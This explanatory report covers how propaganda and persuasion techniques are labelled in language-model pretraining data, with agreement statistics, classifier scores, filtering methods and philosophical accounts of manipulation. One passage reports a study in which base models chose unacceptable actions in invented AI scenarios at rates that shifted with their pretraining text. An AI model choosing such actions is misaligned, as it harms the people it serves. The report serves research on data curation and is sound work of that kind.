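# Labelling propaganda, persuasion techniques and epistemic honesty in the documents language models learn from

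## How documents are labelled and what the labels are meant to do

Readers, researchers and programs label documents to record how the writers try to persuade. Some labels name a rhetorical device, such as loaded language (words chosen for their emotional charge) or whataboutism (answering a charge with a counter-charge). Others mark a fallacy, an unsupported claim or a misleading choice of facts, and a few mark good conduct, such as citing evidence or treating opponents fairly. Credibility ratings of news sites are similar, but they apply to the publisher rather than to individual articles. One proposed use of these labels is to reduce a language model's exposure to manipulative or dishonest writing during training. Whether that would work depends first on how developers train such models.

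### Pretraining, base models and post-training

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run a very large corpus through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that actually come next receive higher probabilities. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) defines the standard objective as the log-probability of each document, which is the sum of log p(token | everything before it) over all its tokens. That sum has no term for whether a sentence is true, so a campaign leaflet and a textbook page of the same length carry about the same weight.

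Most training text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a public archive, has collected snapshots of websites since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus built from 96 of these snapshots. Its filtering rules remove adult sites (identified by address), near-duplicates, pages that a language detector does not classify as English, and pages with a suspicious layout, such as those where 12 per cent or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. None of these rules concerns what a page argues. About 15 trillion tokens remained after filtering.

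Commercial developers rarely publish their data, so open projects give the clearest view of the whole training sequence. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained the models in *Olmo 3* on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code and question answering (midtraining), and then used another 50 or 100 billion to lengthen the texts the models could handle. These steps produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and so may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, in this case using example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Labels on pretraining documents act while the base model is being trained, which took about 47 days for the version with 32 billion parameters, compared with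 about 9 for post-training.

### What developers do with a score

A developer who wants to act on some property of documents needs a score for it. Penedo and colleagues followed what has become the usual procedure when they made FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of their corpus. They had a large model, Llama 3, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and trained a small classifier on 410,000 of those ratings. They then ran the classifier over all 15 trillion tokens, which took 6,000 graphics-processor hours, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more, about 1.3 trillion tokens. A test model trained on the subset correctly answered 37 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 33 per cent for a model trained on the full corpus. In principle, the same procedure could score documents for manipulation instead.

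Such a score can track more than the property it is named after. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz in which rewording pages in the style of Wikipedia reversed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision on about 7 per cent of them. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, also object to single scores because one number mixes several qualities. They label 18 properties separately and have released labels for more than three billion documents. The property closest to persuasion is commercial bias, the degree to which commercial interest influences a text, and there is no label for propaganda, fallacies or honesty.

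After scoring the documents, the developer can drop, weight, tag or rewrite them. Korbak and colleagues compare the first three methods. They split each document into segments (sentences or lines of code) and give each segment a score R, which is higher for more acceptable text.

Dropping leaves out any document whose average R does not exceed a threshold. Weighting multiplies each segment's log-probability by exp(R/β), where β sets how steeply the weight falls as R decreases. With β at 1, a segment that scores 0 counts in full and one that scores −1 has a weight of 0.37; with β at 0.5, the second segment's weight is only 0.14. Tagging keeps every document and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each segment. The model learns what text tends to follow each marker, and the developer then starts it with the "good" marker when using it. Xu and colleagues point out that dropping is an extreme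 case of weighting, with equal weights for the documents kept and zero for the rest.

Rewriting changes the text itself. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite harmful web pages to keep the information and add an explanation of the harm. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes similar rewriting of pages that filters had removed for poor quality rather than harm. The rewritten versions went back into the training pool.

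### Spans, sentences, documents and websites

Consider an invented paragraph from a local newspaper column:

> The council's reckless bus lane is strangling our high street. Shop takings fell 12 per cent in March. Every serious economist opposes the scheme. Act now, or there will be no high street left.

Suppose takings did fall 12 per cent in March, they fell as much in towns without bus lanes, and they recovered in April.

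An annotator can label this text at several levels. The finest in common use is the span, a marked stretch of text that can run from one word to several sentences. Here, a span could be "reckless" or the whole last sentence. In *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a competition in detecting propaganda, the annotators found each span and named its technique in a single step, which produced 8,981 spans in 536 news articles. Annotators need training for this work, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) rules out crowd workers because the techniques take so long to understand and memorise.

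Sentence labels are coarser. The sentence-level task in *Experiments in Detecting Persuasion Techniques in the News* (2019) is to decide whether a sentence contains at least one technique. An annotator might well say yes to the first, third and fourth sentences about the bus lane. The second is true and plainly worded, but a reader would need to know about the other towns and the April figures to avoid being misled by it, and the paragraph mentions neither.

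A document label covers one whole text, such as a newspaper column, while a website label covers every page the newspaper publishes. Labelling by website takes the least work but is the least precise. Several early propaganda corpora gave each article the label of its outlet, a method called distant supervision, which inevitably introduces noise according to *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019). The amount of noise depends on how similar a site's pages are. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, measured this for ten classifiers that score pages by topic or by usefulness for pretraining, and found that between 43 and 62 per cent of the variation was between websites and the rest was within them. The share for manipulative writing could be quite different, since a newspaper can publish match reports and a manipulative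 column about bus lanes on the same site.

At the other extreme, a developer can remove single tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, for keeping medical knowledge out of a model, removing tokens caught as much of the unwanted material as removing whole documents and lost less of the rest. However, medical vocabulary is fairly easy to locate word by word, while a misleading argument may have no particular word at fault.

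Most filters still act on whole documents, so anyone using span labels must convert them into a document score. The score can be the number of labels per 1,000 words, the share of the text that the labels cover, or the severity of the worst span. Suppose an annotator marks four spans in the paragraph: "reckless", "strangling", the sentence about economists and the sentence that begins "Act now". Together they make up 18 of its 34 words. The annotator also rates each span's severity from 0 to 5 and gives the last one a 4, the highest of the four ratings. The document's scores then depend heavily on the text around the paragraph.

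| | Labels per 1,000 words | Share of words marked | Worst span |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paragraph on its own | 118 | 53% | 4 |
| The paragraph at the head of a 1,000-word article, otherwise plain reporting | 4 | 1.8% | 4 |

Each scoring method has a weakness. A count goes up when an annotator splits one passage into two spans, and a share goes up when the annotator draws wider boundaries around a span. Under both, a bad paragraph in a long article can have almost no effect on the score. The worst-span score avoids this problem, but a single mistaken mark can give a whole document a bad score, and long documents offer more places for a mistake.

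### Agreement and accuracy

Before anyone trusts a label, two annotators should be able to apply it separately and reach the same result. Raw agreement overstates how far they do, because two people who flag documents at random will also coincide now and then. Kappa, the usual correction, is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is what chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses the label. It is 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Take 100 documents:

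| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A does not flag | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of 100 documents, A and B both flag 10 and both pass over 70, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each flags 20 per cent, so by chance both would flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the documents and both would pass over 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes expected agreement 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

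Conventions differ on how to interpret such a figure, so the number is more informative than an adjective such as "fair". On the Landis and Koch scale, which *Mining customer product reviews for product development* (2020) reproduces, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair". *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use* takes a stricter rule from Carletta, used in content analysis, which requires more than 0.8 but allows tentative conclusions from 0.68. Under that rule, 0.375 would not support even tentative conclusions.

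High agreement between annotators can be misleading when a label is rare. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), two annotators agreed on 98.99 per cent of items for one seldom-used tag, yet their kappa was nearly zero. Almost all of their agreement was that the tag was absent, and they hardly ever agreed on where it was present. Many propaganda techniques are similarly rare. A related measure, alpha, can handle more than two annotators and missing labels.

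Agreement is harder to measure for spans, because annotators may disagree about where a span begins and ends as well as about its label. If one marks "reckless" and the other "reckless bus lane", they have probably noticed the same thing. The gamma coefficient matches up different annotators' spans and corrects for chance over position and category together. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the overlap between each pair of annotators, though small boundary differences lower the score. For *ProBel* (2026), at least two people labelled each article, and an expert then settled their disagreements. The published gamma compares the individual annotators with the settled version, which tends to raise the score because that version was based on their own labels.

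Accuracy measures require labels that someone has accepted as correct. Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, recall is the share of items that should be flagged that are, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If A's labels above were correct, B would have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.5. Maini and colleagues worried more about missing harmful pages than about losing harmless ones, so they ran two classifiers and took the higher score, which raises recall but lowers precision somewhat.

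The accepted labels used for testing often come from a model. The FineWeb-Edu classifier reached an F1 of 82 per cent against Llama 3's ratings, and Idahl and colleagues tested their labels against those of Gemini 3 Pro, a larger commercial model. Both results show how well a small model copies a large one, but not whether a careful human reader would agree with the labels.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of documents that really have the property. A labeller that catches 80 per cent of manipulative documents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others has a precision of 94 per cent and an F1 of 0.86 on a test set where half the documents are manipulative. In a million web pages of which 1 per cent are manipulative, the same labeller flags 8,000 pages correctly and 49,500 wrongly, so its precision drops to 14 per cent and its F1 to 0.24.

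### The argument for labelling pretraining data

The case for using these labels on pretraining data has four premises:

1. The labels pick out manipulative or dishonest text.
2. People or programs can apply them consistently to billions of documents.
3. Pretraining on such text makes a model more manipulative, dishonest or sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear).
4. Removing, tagging or rewriting the text helps, without costing the model knowledge or the ability to resist manipulation.

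The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the first is false, even a perfectly consistent filter will remove the wrong documents. The first is also the most open to dispute over the meaning of words, since "manipulative" here means moving readers by methods that bypass or exploit their judgement, and people disagree about which methods do that. Someone with excellent evidence against the bus lane might still call it reckless.

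The second premise depends partly on how much compute labelling takes. *Gaperon* (2025), a project to train English and French models, ran a small quality classifier on 6.5 billion documents in roughly 2,800 GPU hours, but the classifier read only the first 512 tokens of each. With the fastest set-up Idahl and colleagues report for their best model, which takes 10.3 GPU hours per million documents, the same number would take about 67,000 hours. Larger models need far more time. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) took about 24 hours on one processor to label political slant in 100,000 documents, so 6.5 billion would take more than 1.5 million hours. The comparison is rough because document lengths and hardware differ, but it suggests that a small classifier could handle the volume. It is less clear whether one could make judgements this fine.

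There is general evidence for the third premise. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on corpora that differed only in how they portrayed AI systems, then had the models choose between an acceptable and an unacceptable action in invented scenarios. The base model trained on ordinary web text chose the unacceptable action 45 per cent of the time, and the one trained without most discussion of AI did so 31 per cent of the time. So pretraining text can shift how a model behaves. But the text that varied was about AI, and a model that learns a role from descriptions of AI systems may not learn a style of argument from newspaper columns.

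The same experiment complicates the fourth premise. When Tice and colleagues left the web text alone and added about 1 per cent synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, the rate fell to 9 per cent, much lower than removal had brought it. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, that model's rate was still 9 per cent, while the ordinary model's was 34 per cent. Korbak and colleagues doubt removal for a different reason. They argue that filtering out everything undesirable makes a model less capable, so the unwanted text should stay in the corpus and training should discourage the model from imitating it.

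## Propaganda and persuasion techniques: the label sets and how far annotators agree

The technique labels in current datasets descend from teaching material from the 1930s. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American organisation that taught the public to recognise propaganda, described seven devices: name calling, glittering generalities (vague words of praise such as "freedom"), transfer (carrying the prestige or disgrace of one thing to another), testimonial (an endorsement by a well-known person), plain folks (a speaker posing as an ordinary citizen), card stacking (presenting only the facts that suit one side) and bandwagon (urging people to join in because everyone else has).

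Later writers drew up longer lists. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* counts at least 24 techniques in one handbook of argument and 67 in the early 2019 version of Wikipedia's article on the subject. The lists differ mainly because some authors leave out techniques and others define one technique broadly enough to include several from another list, so a longer list does not necessarily cover more text.

### From 18 techniques to 23

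*Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* introduced the Propaganda Techniques Corpus in 2019, a collection of labelled news articles that several later datasets build on. The compilers chose 18 techniques that occur in journalism and that an annotator can judge from the article alone. They excluded card stacking because an annotator would have to consult other sources to find out what the writer had left out.

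Some of the techniques they kept do not fully meet that condition either. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* illustrates minimisation (making something seem less important than it is) with Donald Trump's statement that the coronavirus risk to Americans "remains very low". A reader needs some idea of how high the risk was to tell whether the statement plays it down.

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in which teams test their programs on the same language data. For the 2020 competition, the organisers reused the 18-technique annotations but cut the labels to 14, because the rarest techniques had too few examples. They merged whataboutism, straw man (refuting a distorted version of an opponent's view) and red herring (raising something irrelevant) into one label. They also merged bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum (discrediting an idea by linking it to a hated group), and dropped the label for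 deliberate vagueness.

For the next year's competition, *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021) collected 950 memes from 26 public Facebook groups on politics, vaccines, COVID-19 and gender equality. They separated the merged techniques again, restored the vagueness label, and added smears (attacks on someone's reputation) and glittering generalities. They also used two labels that apply only to images, transfer and appeal to strong emotions. Annotators found smears in 263 memes when they read only the text, but in 602 when they also saw the image.

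SemEval-2023 Task 3 returned to news, with articles in nine languages that *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) lists, among them English, Polish, Georgian and Greek. According to *Hitachi at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023), a paper by one of the competing teams, the articles date from 2020 to mid-2022 and came from material suspected of spreading misinformation. The programs had to name the techniques in each paragraph, choosing from 23. *ProBel*, the Arabic and English dataset of 2026, uses the same 23 techniques in the same six groups:

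| Group | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language; exaggeration or minimisation; vagueness; repetition |
| Attacks on reputation | Name calling; questioning the reputation; doubt; guilt by association; appeal to hypocrisy |
| Justification | Appeal to authority; appeal to fear or prejudice; appeal to popularity; appeal to values; flag-waving |
| Simplification | Causal oversimplification; consequential oversimplification (predicting a chain of results from one step); false dilemma |
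| Calls | Slogans; conversation killer; appeal to time (arguing that the moment to act has come) |
| Distraction | Red herring; straw man; whataboutism |

Some of these are older labels with new names. "Conversation killer" corresponds to the earlier "thought-terminating cliché", a stock phrase such as "it is what it is" that discourages further discussion, and "appeal to popularity" corresponds to "bandwagon". SemEval-2024 Task 4 used memes again, this time in four languages, and arranged 22 techniques in a hierarchy.

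| Year | Label set | Techniques | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s | Institute for Propaganda Analysis | 7 | Public education |
| 2019 | Propaganda Techniques Corpus | 18 | English news |
| 2020 | *SemEval-2020 Task 11* | 14 | English news |
| 2021 | Dimitrov and colleagues | 22 | English memes |
| 2023 | SemEval-2023 Task 3 | 23 | News in nine languages |
| 2024 | SemEval-2024 Task 4 | 22 | Memes in four languages |

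Five of the Institute's seven devices appear in at least one of these lists, with testimonial now part of appeal to authority. The other two, plain folks and card stacking, appear in none of the lists from 2019 to 2023. The changes also make datasets hard to pool. A program trained on the 2020 labels cannot learn to distinguish a straw man from whataboutism, and merging the 2021 and 2023 data requires deciding whether a smear is the same as questioning a reputation.

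### The commonest techniques

Eight techniques account for about 89 per cent of the 7,485 spans in the 2019 corpus. The definitions below are shorter versions of the ones the annotators received. The examples come from the two papers on the corpus or from the annotators' instructions.

| Technique | Definition | Example | Spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Words with strong emotional implications, good or bad | "childish shouting" | 2,547 |
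| Name calling or labelling | Giving the target a label that the audience fears, hates or admires | "Bush the Lesser" | 1,294 |
| Repetition | Repeating a message until the audience accepts it | Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" | 767 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Making something seem larger, better, worse or less important than it is | "the best of the best" | 571 |
| Doubt | Questioning the credibility of someone or something | "Is he ready to be the Mayor?" | 562 |
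| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Winning support by making people anxious about the alternative | Calling for a halt to refugees because "they are terrorists" | 367 |
| Flag-waving | Using national or group feeling to justify an action | Promising that a war will give "our country" a better future | 330 |
| Causal oversimplification | Assuming one cause where there are several, including scapegoating | Blaming dearer petrol on a president who took office a month ago | 233 |

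The figure for repetition is somewhat inflated because annotators marked both the original phrase and each repeat. Bandwagon has only 17 spans and straw man only 15, too few to train a program or to measure its accuracy with confidence.

Later collections are just as uneven. In the SemEval-2023 training data, loaded language makes up 22 per cent of the labels, name calling 16 per cent and doubt 13 per cent, according to *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024). The study left out seven of the 23 techniques because each made up less than 2 per cent. Any score that adds up labels across techniques will therefore depend mostly on the few common ones, and the most common, loaded language, concerns the choice of individual words.

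### Labelling the bus-lane paragraph

The table applies these definitions to the newspaper paragraph about the bus lane. The middle column gives a plausible labelling with the 18 techniques, and the last column gives alternatives that a careful annotator could defend.

| Words | Label | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "reckless" | Loaded language | Name calling, with the span extended to "reckless bus lane" |
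| "strangling" | Loaded language | Exaggeration, with the span extended to "strangling our high street" |
| "Shop takings fell 12 per cent in March." | None | Causal oversimplification, together with the sentence before it |
| "Every serious economist opposes the scheme." | Appeal to authority | Exaggeration, because of "every", or bandwagon |
| "Act now, or there will be no high street left." | Appeal to fear and black-and-white fallacy | Appeal to time, with the 23 techniques |

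The annotators' instructions, reproduced in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, settle some of these choices. Annotators can apply several labels to the same words. One example, a choice between going to war and perishing, counts as both an appeal to fear and a black-and-white fallacy (presenting two options as the only ones). The last sentence about the high street has the same structure. In another example, "killing" is loaded language and "killing a grandma" is exaggeration, so both readings of "strangling" have some support.

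The sentence about shop takings is harder to label, and annotators are most likely to leave it unmarked, though it is the one most likely to mislead readers. In the petrol example, the writer states outright that the president caused the price rise. The columnist only puts the fall in takings next to the complaint about the bus lane and leaves readers to connect them, so an annotator has to decide whether an implied cause counts. Even if it does, the label would not record that the columnist left out the facts about other towns and April. That omission is card stacking, which is not on the list.

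Technique labels also apply regardless of who is speaking. In the 2019 corpus, "BUILD THE WALL!" is marked as a slogan even though the sentence only reports that Trump tweeted it. If another newspaper quoted the columnist's last sentence to criticise it, an annotator following the same practice would mark the quotation too.

### How annotators built the corpora

The 536 articles in the 2020 corpus appeared between mid-2017 and early 2019. They came from 13 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that profiles news sources, classed as propaganda outlets and 36 that it did not. The sample leans towards the propaganda outlets, which supplied 372 of the 451 articles in the 2019 version. One of them, Freedom Outpost, supplied 133.

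Even in this collection, most sentences contained no technique. *Experiments in Detecting Persuasion Techniques in the News* includes a trivial program that flags every sentence. Its precision on the 2019 test articles was 23.9 per cent, which is therefore the share of sentences that contained a technique. The rate in a general web corpus could be quite different, because the compilers of this collection sought out propaganda.

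The researchers hired professional annotators because, in preliminary trials, ordinary annotators could not set their own opinions aside and seldom recognised propaganda in texts they agreed with. The professionals, from a company called A Data Pro, had experience of labelling language data but were not experts in propaganda. They worked from definitions, examples and a flowchart, and were told to keep their emotions out of the task and to mark as few words as possible.

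Two annotators first labelled each article separately. They then met a third person, the consolidator, to discuss doubtful cases, such as spans that only one of them had found or that they had bounded or labelled differently. Two teams working this way spent 395 hours on the 451 articles of the first version, or about 53 minutes per article. At least three further experts reviewed the resulting annotations for the 90 articles that the organisers added as the test set in 2020.

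*ProBel* is larger but has shorter texts. It contains about 21,000 Arabic items and more than 25,000 English ones, mostly sentences or paragraphs from the news, with some Arabic posts from Twitter. The English articles come from 42 sources and date from late 2023 and early 2024. Much of the collection is about politics and the Israeli–Palestinian war.

Every item also has a yes-or-no propaganda label, which is yes if the item contains at least one marked span. By this rule, 28 per cent of the English items and 64 per cent of the Arabic ones are labelled propaganda. This threshold is low, since the word "reckless" alone would be enough to label the first sentence about the bus lane as propaganda.

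### How to score spans that partly overlap

The usual scoring method gives partial credit to a program that marks "reckless bus lane" where the annotators marked only "reckless". Dimitrov and colleagues define the method as follows. Let S be the set of spans that the program marks and T the set that the annotators marked. For each pair of spans s and t with the same technique, count the characters they share, written |s ∩ t|. Then

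precision = (1 / |S|) × the sum of |s ∩ t| / |s|

recall = (1 / |T|) × the sum of |s ∩ t| / |t|

where |S| and |T| are the numbers of spans and |s| and |t| are their lengths in characters. A pair with different techniques adds nothing.

Suppose the annotators labelled "reckless" (8 characters) and "strangling" (10 characters) in the first sentence as loaded language. A program that gives the same label only to "reckless bus lane" (17 characters) has a precision of 8/17, or 0.47. Its recall is 0.5, because it covers all of one span and none of the other.

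| What the program marks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reckless bus lane", as loaded language | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| "reckless bus lane", as name calling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole sentence (62 characters), as loaded language | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The second program scores zero, even though name calling is a defensible label, as the bus-lane example shows. The first and third have similar F1 scores, but one misses half of the loaded words and the other marks everything, so anyone choosing a program to filter documents would need to see precision and recall separately.

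In 2020 the organisers also ran a task in which programs only had to find the spans. For that task, they ignored each span's technique label and merged overlapping spans before scoring.

### How far annotators agree

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* measures agreement with gamma, once for the spans alone and once for the spans with their labels. The results for the two teams were:

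| Comparison | Spans only | Spans with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 with annotator 2 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Annotator 3 with annotator 4 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Annotator 1 with the final labels | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Annotator 2 with the final labels | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Annotator 3 with the final labels | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Annotator 4 with the final labels | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The top two rows show the agreement between two trained annotators who read the same article independently. An earlier trial with four annotators and six articles had produced similar values, 0.34 for spans and 0.31 with labels, and the compilers added the consolidation stage because these values were low. Gamma is a strict measure, but they considered the agreement low even so.

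The other four rows average about 0.6, the figure *SemEval-2020 Task 11* reports for the corpus. The annotators had helped settle those final labels, so the top two rows are a better guide to how consistently people can apply the techniques.

The annotators disagreed mostly about whether to mark a passage at all. Requiring the labels to match lowers gamma between them by only 0.06, so when two people marked the same words, they usually chose the same technique. After discussion, the teams accepted 5,921 (53 per cent) of the 11,122 marks made by only one annotator as ones a colleague had missed, and dropped the rest. The share accepted ranged from 31 per cent for annotator 4 to 70 per cent for annotator 1.

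If the counts are comparable, those 5,921 marks make up nearly four fifths of the 7,485 final labels. A single reader would have missed a large part of them. Scores such as labels per 1,000 words therefore depend partly on how many people read each article and whether they compared their labels.

Later figures are hard to compare with these because each project measured something different. *ProBel* reports a gamma of 0.535 for English and 0.546 for Arabic against the final labels. The comparable figure from the earlier corpus is about 0.6, so there is no sign that annotators have become more consistent.

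*Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* added span labels for 20 techniques to 1,266 articles about two major events in India. The average overlap between pairs of annotators was 0.63, measured on only 20 articles with 46 spans. This test deliberately included borderline cases, so agreement on ordinary articles might be higher.

The highest agreement between two annotators comes from social media. In *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text*, Salman, Hanif and colleagues (2023) had two annotators label 1,030 posts that mix English with Urdu in Latin script, and the annotators reached an alpha of 0.76. The length of the posts probably helped. They average 148 characters, against more than 5,000 for an article in the 2020 corpus, so there is far less text in which to miss a technique. It probably also helped that the two annotators trained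 together in several rounds and discarded posts on which they could not agree. Salman and colleagues still found that, as in the news corpus, most disagreements arose because one annotator missed a technique that the other had marked.

Short texts, joint training and discussion therefore seem to help annotators agree, though their effects are hard to separate when the measures of agreement also differ. A web corpus consists largely of longer documents, and no one could discuss billions of them. People could still discuss a small sample thoroughly and train a program on the resulting labels, as the competitions attempted.

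### How well programs reproduce the labels

In 2020 the best program for finding spans reached an F1 of 51.74, with a precision of 55.76 and a recall of 48.27 (all on a scale of 0 to 100). The best program for naming techniques scored 63.74. These are the figures after the organisers corrected an error in their scoring software.

The second task was easier than it sounds, because programs received the annotators' spans and only had to choose among 14 labels. A program that used only the length of each span scored 25.20. The winner's scores for individual techniques ranged from 78.27 for loaded language and 75.80 for name calling down to 8.33 for the merged class of bandwagon and reductio ad Hitlerum.

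To label raw text, a developer needs a program that can do both tasks at once. The best model in *Experiments in Detecting Persuasion Techniques in the News* scored an F1 of 22.58 on the combined task in 2019, and the winner of a competition that year scored 24.88. These low scores were one reason the organisers split the task in two for 2020.

SemEval-2023 avoided the problem of boundaries by asking for labels on whole paragraphs. Its organisers supplied 26,663 paragraphs in six languages for training and development (*KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, 2023). *Legend at ArAIEval Shared Task* (2023) reports that the leading system scored between 36 and 55 in these languages and between 26 and 45 in languages it had not trained on. The drop is relevant to web text, which contains many languages that have no such labels.

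The results in *ProBel* are more recent, and they show how the difficulty increases with the level of detail. The best English scores, from several different models, were:

| Task | Best F1, English |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the text contains any technique | 0.741 |
| Name the groups, out of six | 0.449 |
| Name the techniques, out of 23 | 0.392 |
| Mark the exact words and name the technique | 0.255 |

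The first row averages the F1 scores for propaganda and non-propaganda, and a coin toss would score 0.470 on that measure. The rows are therefore not strictly comparable, but the measure does not cause the drop from the second row to the third. Scores for Arabic were higher on every task, reaching 0.421 for marking spans and naming the techniques in them. Techniques are more frequent in the Arabic texts, and the three most common occur in 95 per cent of the items that contain any.

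The English score for the last task, 0.255, is close to the 24.88 of 2019. The articles, label sets and amount of training data all differ, so the similar scores do not rule out progress. The 2026 score also comes from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might do better with the same training. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, scored 0.218 without training on the task. Part of the difficulty must come from the labels themselves, since a program is unlikely to match one set of annotators' spans closely when a second annotator working alone would not.

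Scores again differ widely between techniques, which the averages don't show. On English text, one *ProBel* model that handles every task in both languages scored 0.440 for loaded language, 0.291 for name calling, 0.121 for appeals to fear and 0.053 for exaggeration. It scored zero on causal oversimplification, despite having 40 test examples, and on ten of the 11 techniques with fewer than 20 examples. Most of the labels it gets right on English text would therefore be for loaded language and name calling.

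## Manipulation and ordinary advocacy: whether technique labels tell them apart

The argument for filtering training data by technique labels depends on the labels picking out manipulative text. But a campaigner with a good case may use the same techniques as a liar, so it matters how manipulation differs from other ways of changing people's minds.

### Propaganda, persuasion and advocacy

Persuasion is any attempt to change what people think or do by communicating with them. Advocacy is persuasion for one side of a question, usually done openly, as when a lawyer speaks for a client or a charity campaigns for a new law. Neither word implies a fault, but "propaganda" now usually does.

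The Institute for Propaganda Analysis gave a neutral definition of propaganda in 1938. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* quotes it as an expression of opinion or action "deliberately designed to influence opinions or actions" of other people for some predetermined end. This definition also fits ordinary advocacy, and Ross (2002) objects in *Understanding Propaganda* that it fits a parent who tells a child to go to bed. The Institute also thought that propaganda threatened people's ability to decide for themselves, but its definition doesn't explain why.

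Ross proposes four conditions instead:

1. The message is epistemically defective, meaning that it is false, inappropriate, or connected to other beliefs in a misleading or unwarranted way.
2. Someone uses it with the intention of persuading.
3. The audience is a socially significant group of people.
4. The persuader acts on behalf of a political institution, organisation or cause.

Only the first condition makes propaganda bad. Ross illustrates it with the advertising claim "No aspirin has been proven more effective." The claim may well be true, because all brands of aspirin work equally well at the same dose, but it leads readers to believe this brand is the best.

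Ross rejected two simpler tests for propaganda: whether it appeals to emotion and whether it lies. Emotions can be appropriate, and some propaganda uses valid arguments with false premises instead of emotional appeals. Lying fails as a test because many propagandists believe their own message and others mislead without stating anything false. In a 1990 campaign advertisement for the US senator Jesse Helms, white hands crumpled a job rejection letter while a voice blamed a racial quota. Ross found nothing false in the advertisement, but it suggested that Helms's opponent, Harvey Gantt, supported such quotas, which Gantt had publicly opposed.

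Jason Stanley gives a more political account in *Propaganda Defined*, a chapter of his book *How Propaganda Works* (2015). He concentrates on speech that appeals to democratic ideals while working against them, such as a politician's claim that a law protects fair elections when it stops eligible people from voting. The audience misses the contradiction because of flawed beliefs it already holds. Stanley also accepts that some propaganda serves good ends. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* opposes this extension, arguing that there is no good reason to count legitimate public communication as propaganda. It therefore defends Ross's 2002 account, even against Ross's own later revision. The dispute matters for filtering because, on Stanley's view, a correct propaganda label is not by itself a reason to remove a text.

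Hyska (2023), in *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda*, questions Ross and Stanley's shared assumption that propaganda depends on some irrationality in its audience. Syrian state media under Hafiz al-Asad called him the country's "premier pharmacist", which nobody believed. Following the political scientists Lisa Wedeen and Haifeng Huang, Hyska argues that such claims work by showing that the state can fill the media with absurdities. A citizen who concludes that the state is powerful enough to crush opposition has drawn a reasonable inference from good evidence.

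Hyska's other main example is "propaganda by the deed", a nineteenth-century anarchist term for actions that demonstrate a political point. At an 1877 protest in Berne, the police attacked demonstrators for displaying a red flag, which gave Swiss workers evidence that they were less free than they had thought. Hyska concludes that a definition of propaganda should focus on its political role rather than on faults in individual reasoning. Technique labels would capture little of that role. An annotator could mark "premier pharmacist" as exaggeration, but the label would not explain how the phrase works, and the events in Berne were not a text that an annotator could label.

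### What makes influence manipulative

Manipulation is broader than propaganda, since it need not be political and can have a single target. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, distinguishes it from coercion and rational persuasion. But counting every other kind of influence as manipulation would be too simple, because that would include charm and inspiration.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts of manipulation by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Some philosophers combine these ideas, and others doubt that a definition is possible.

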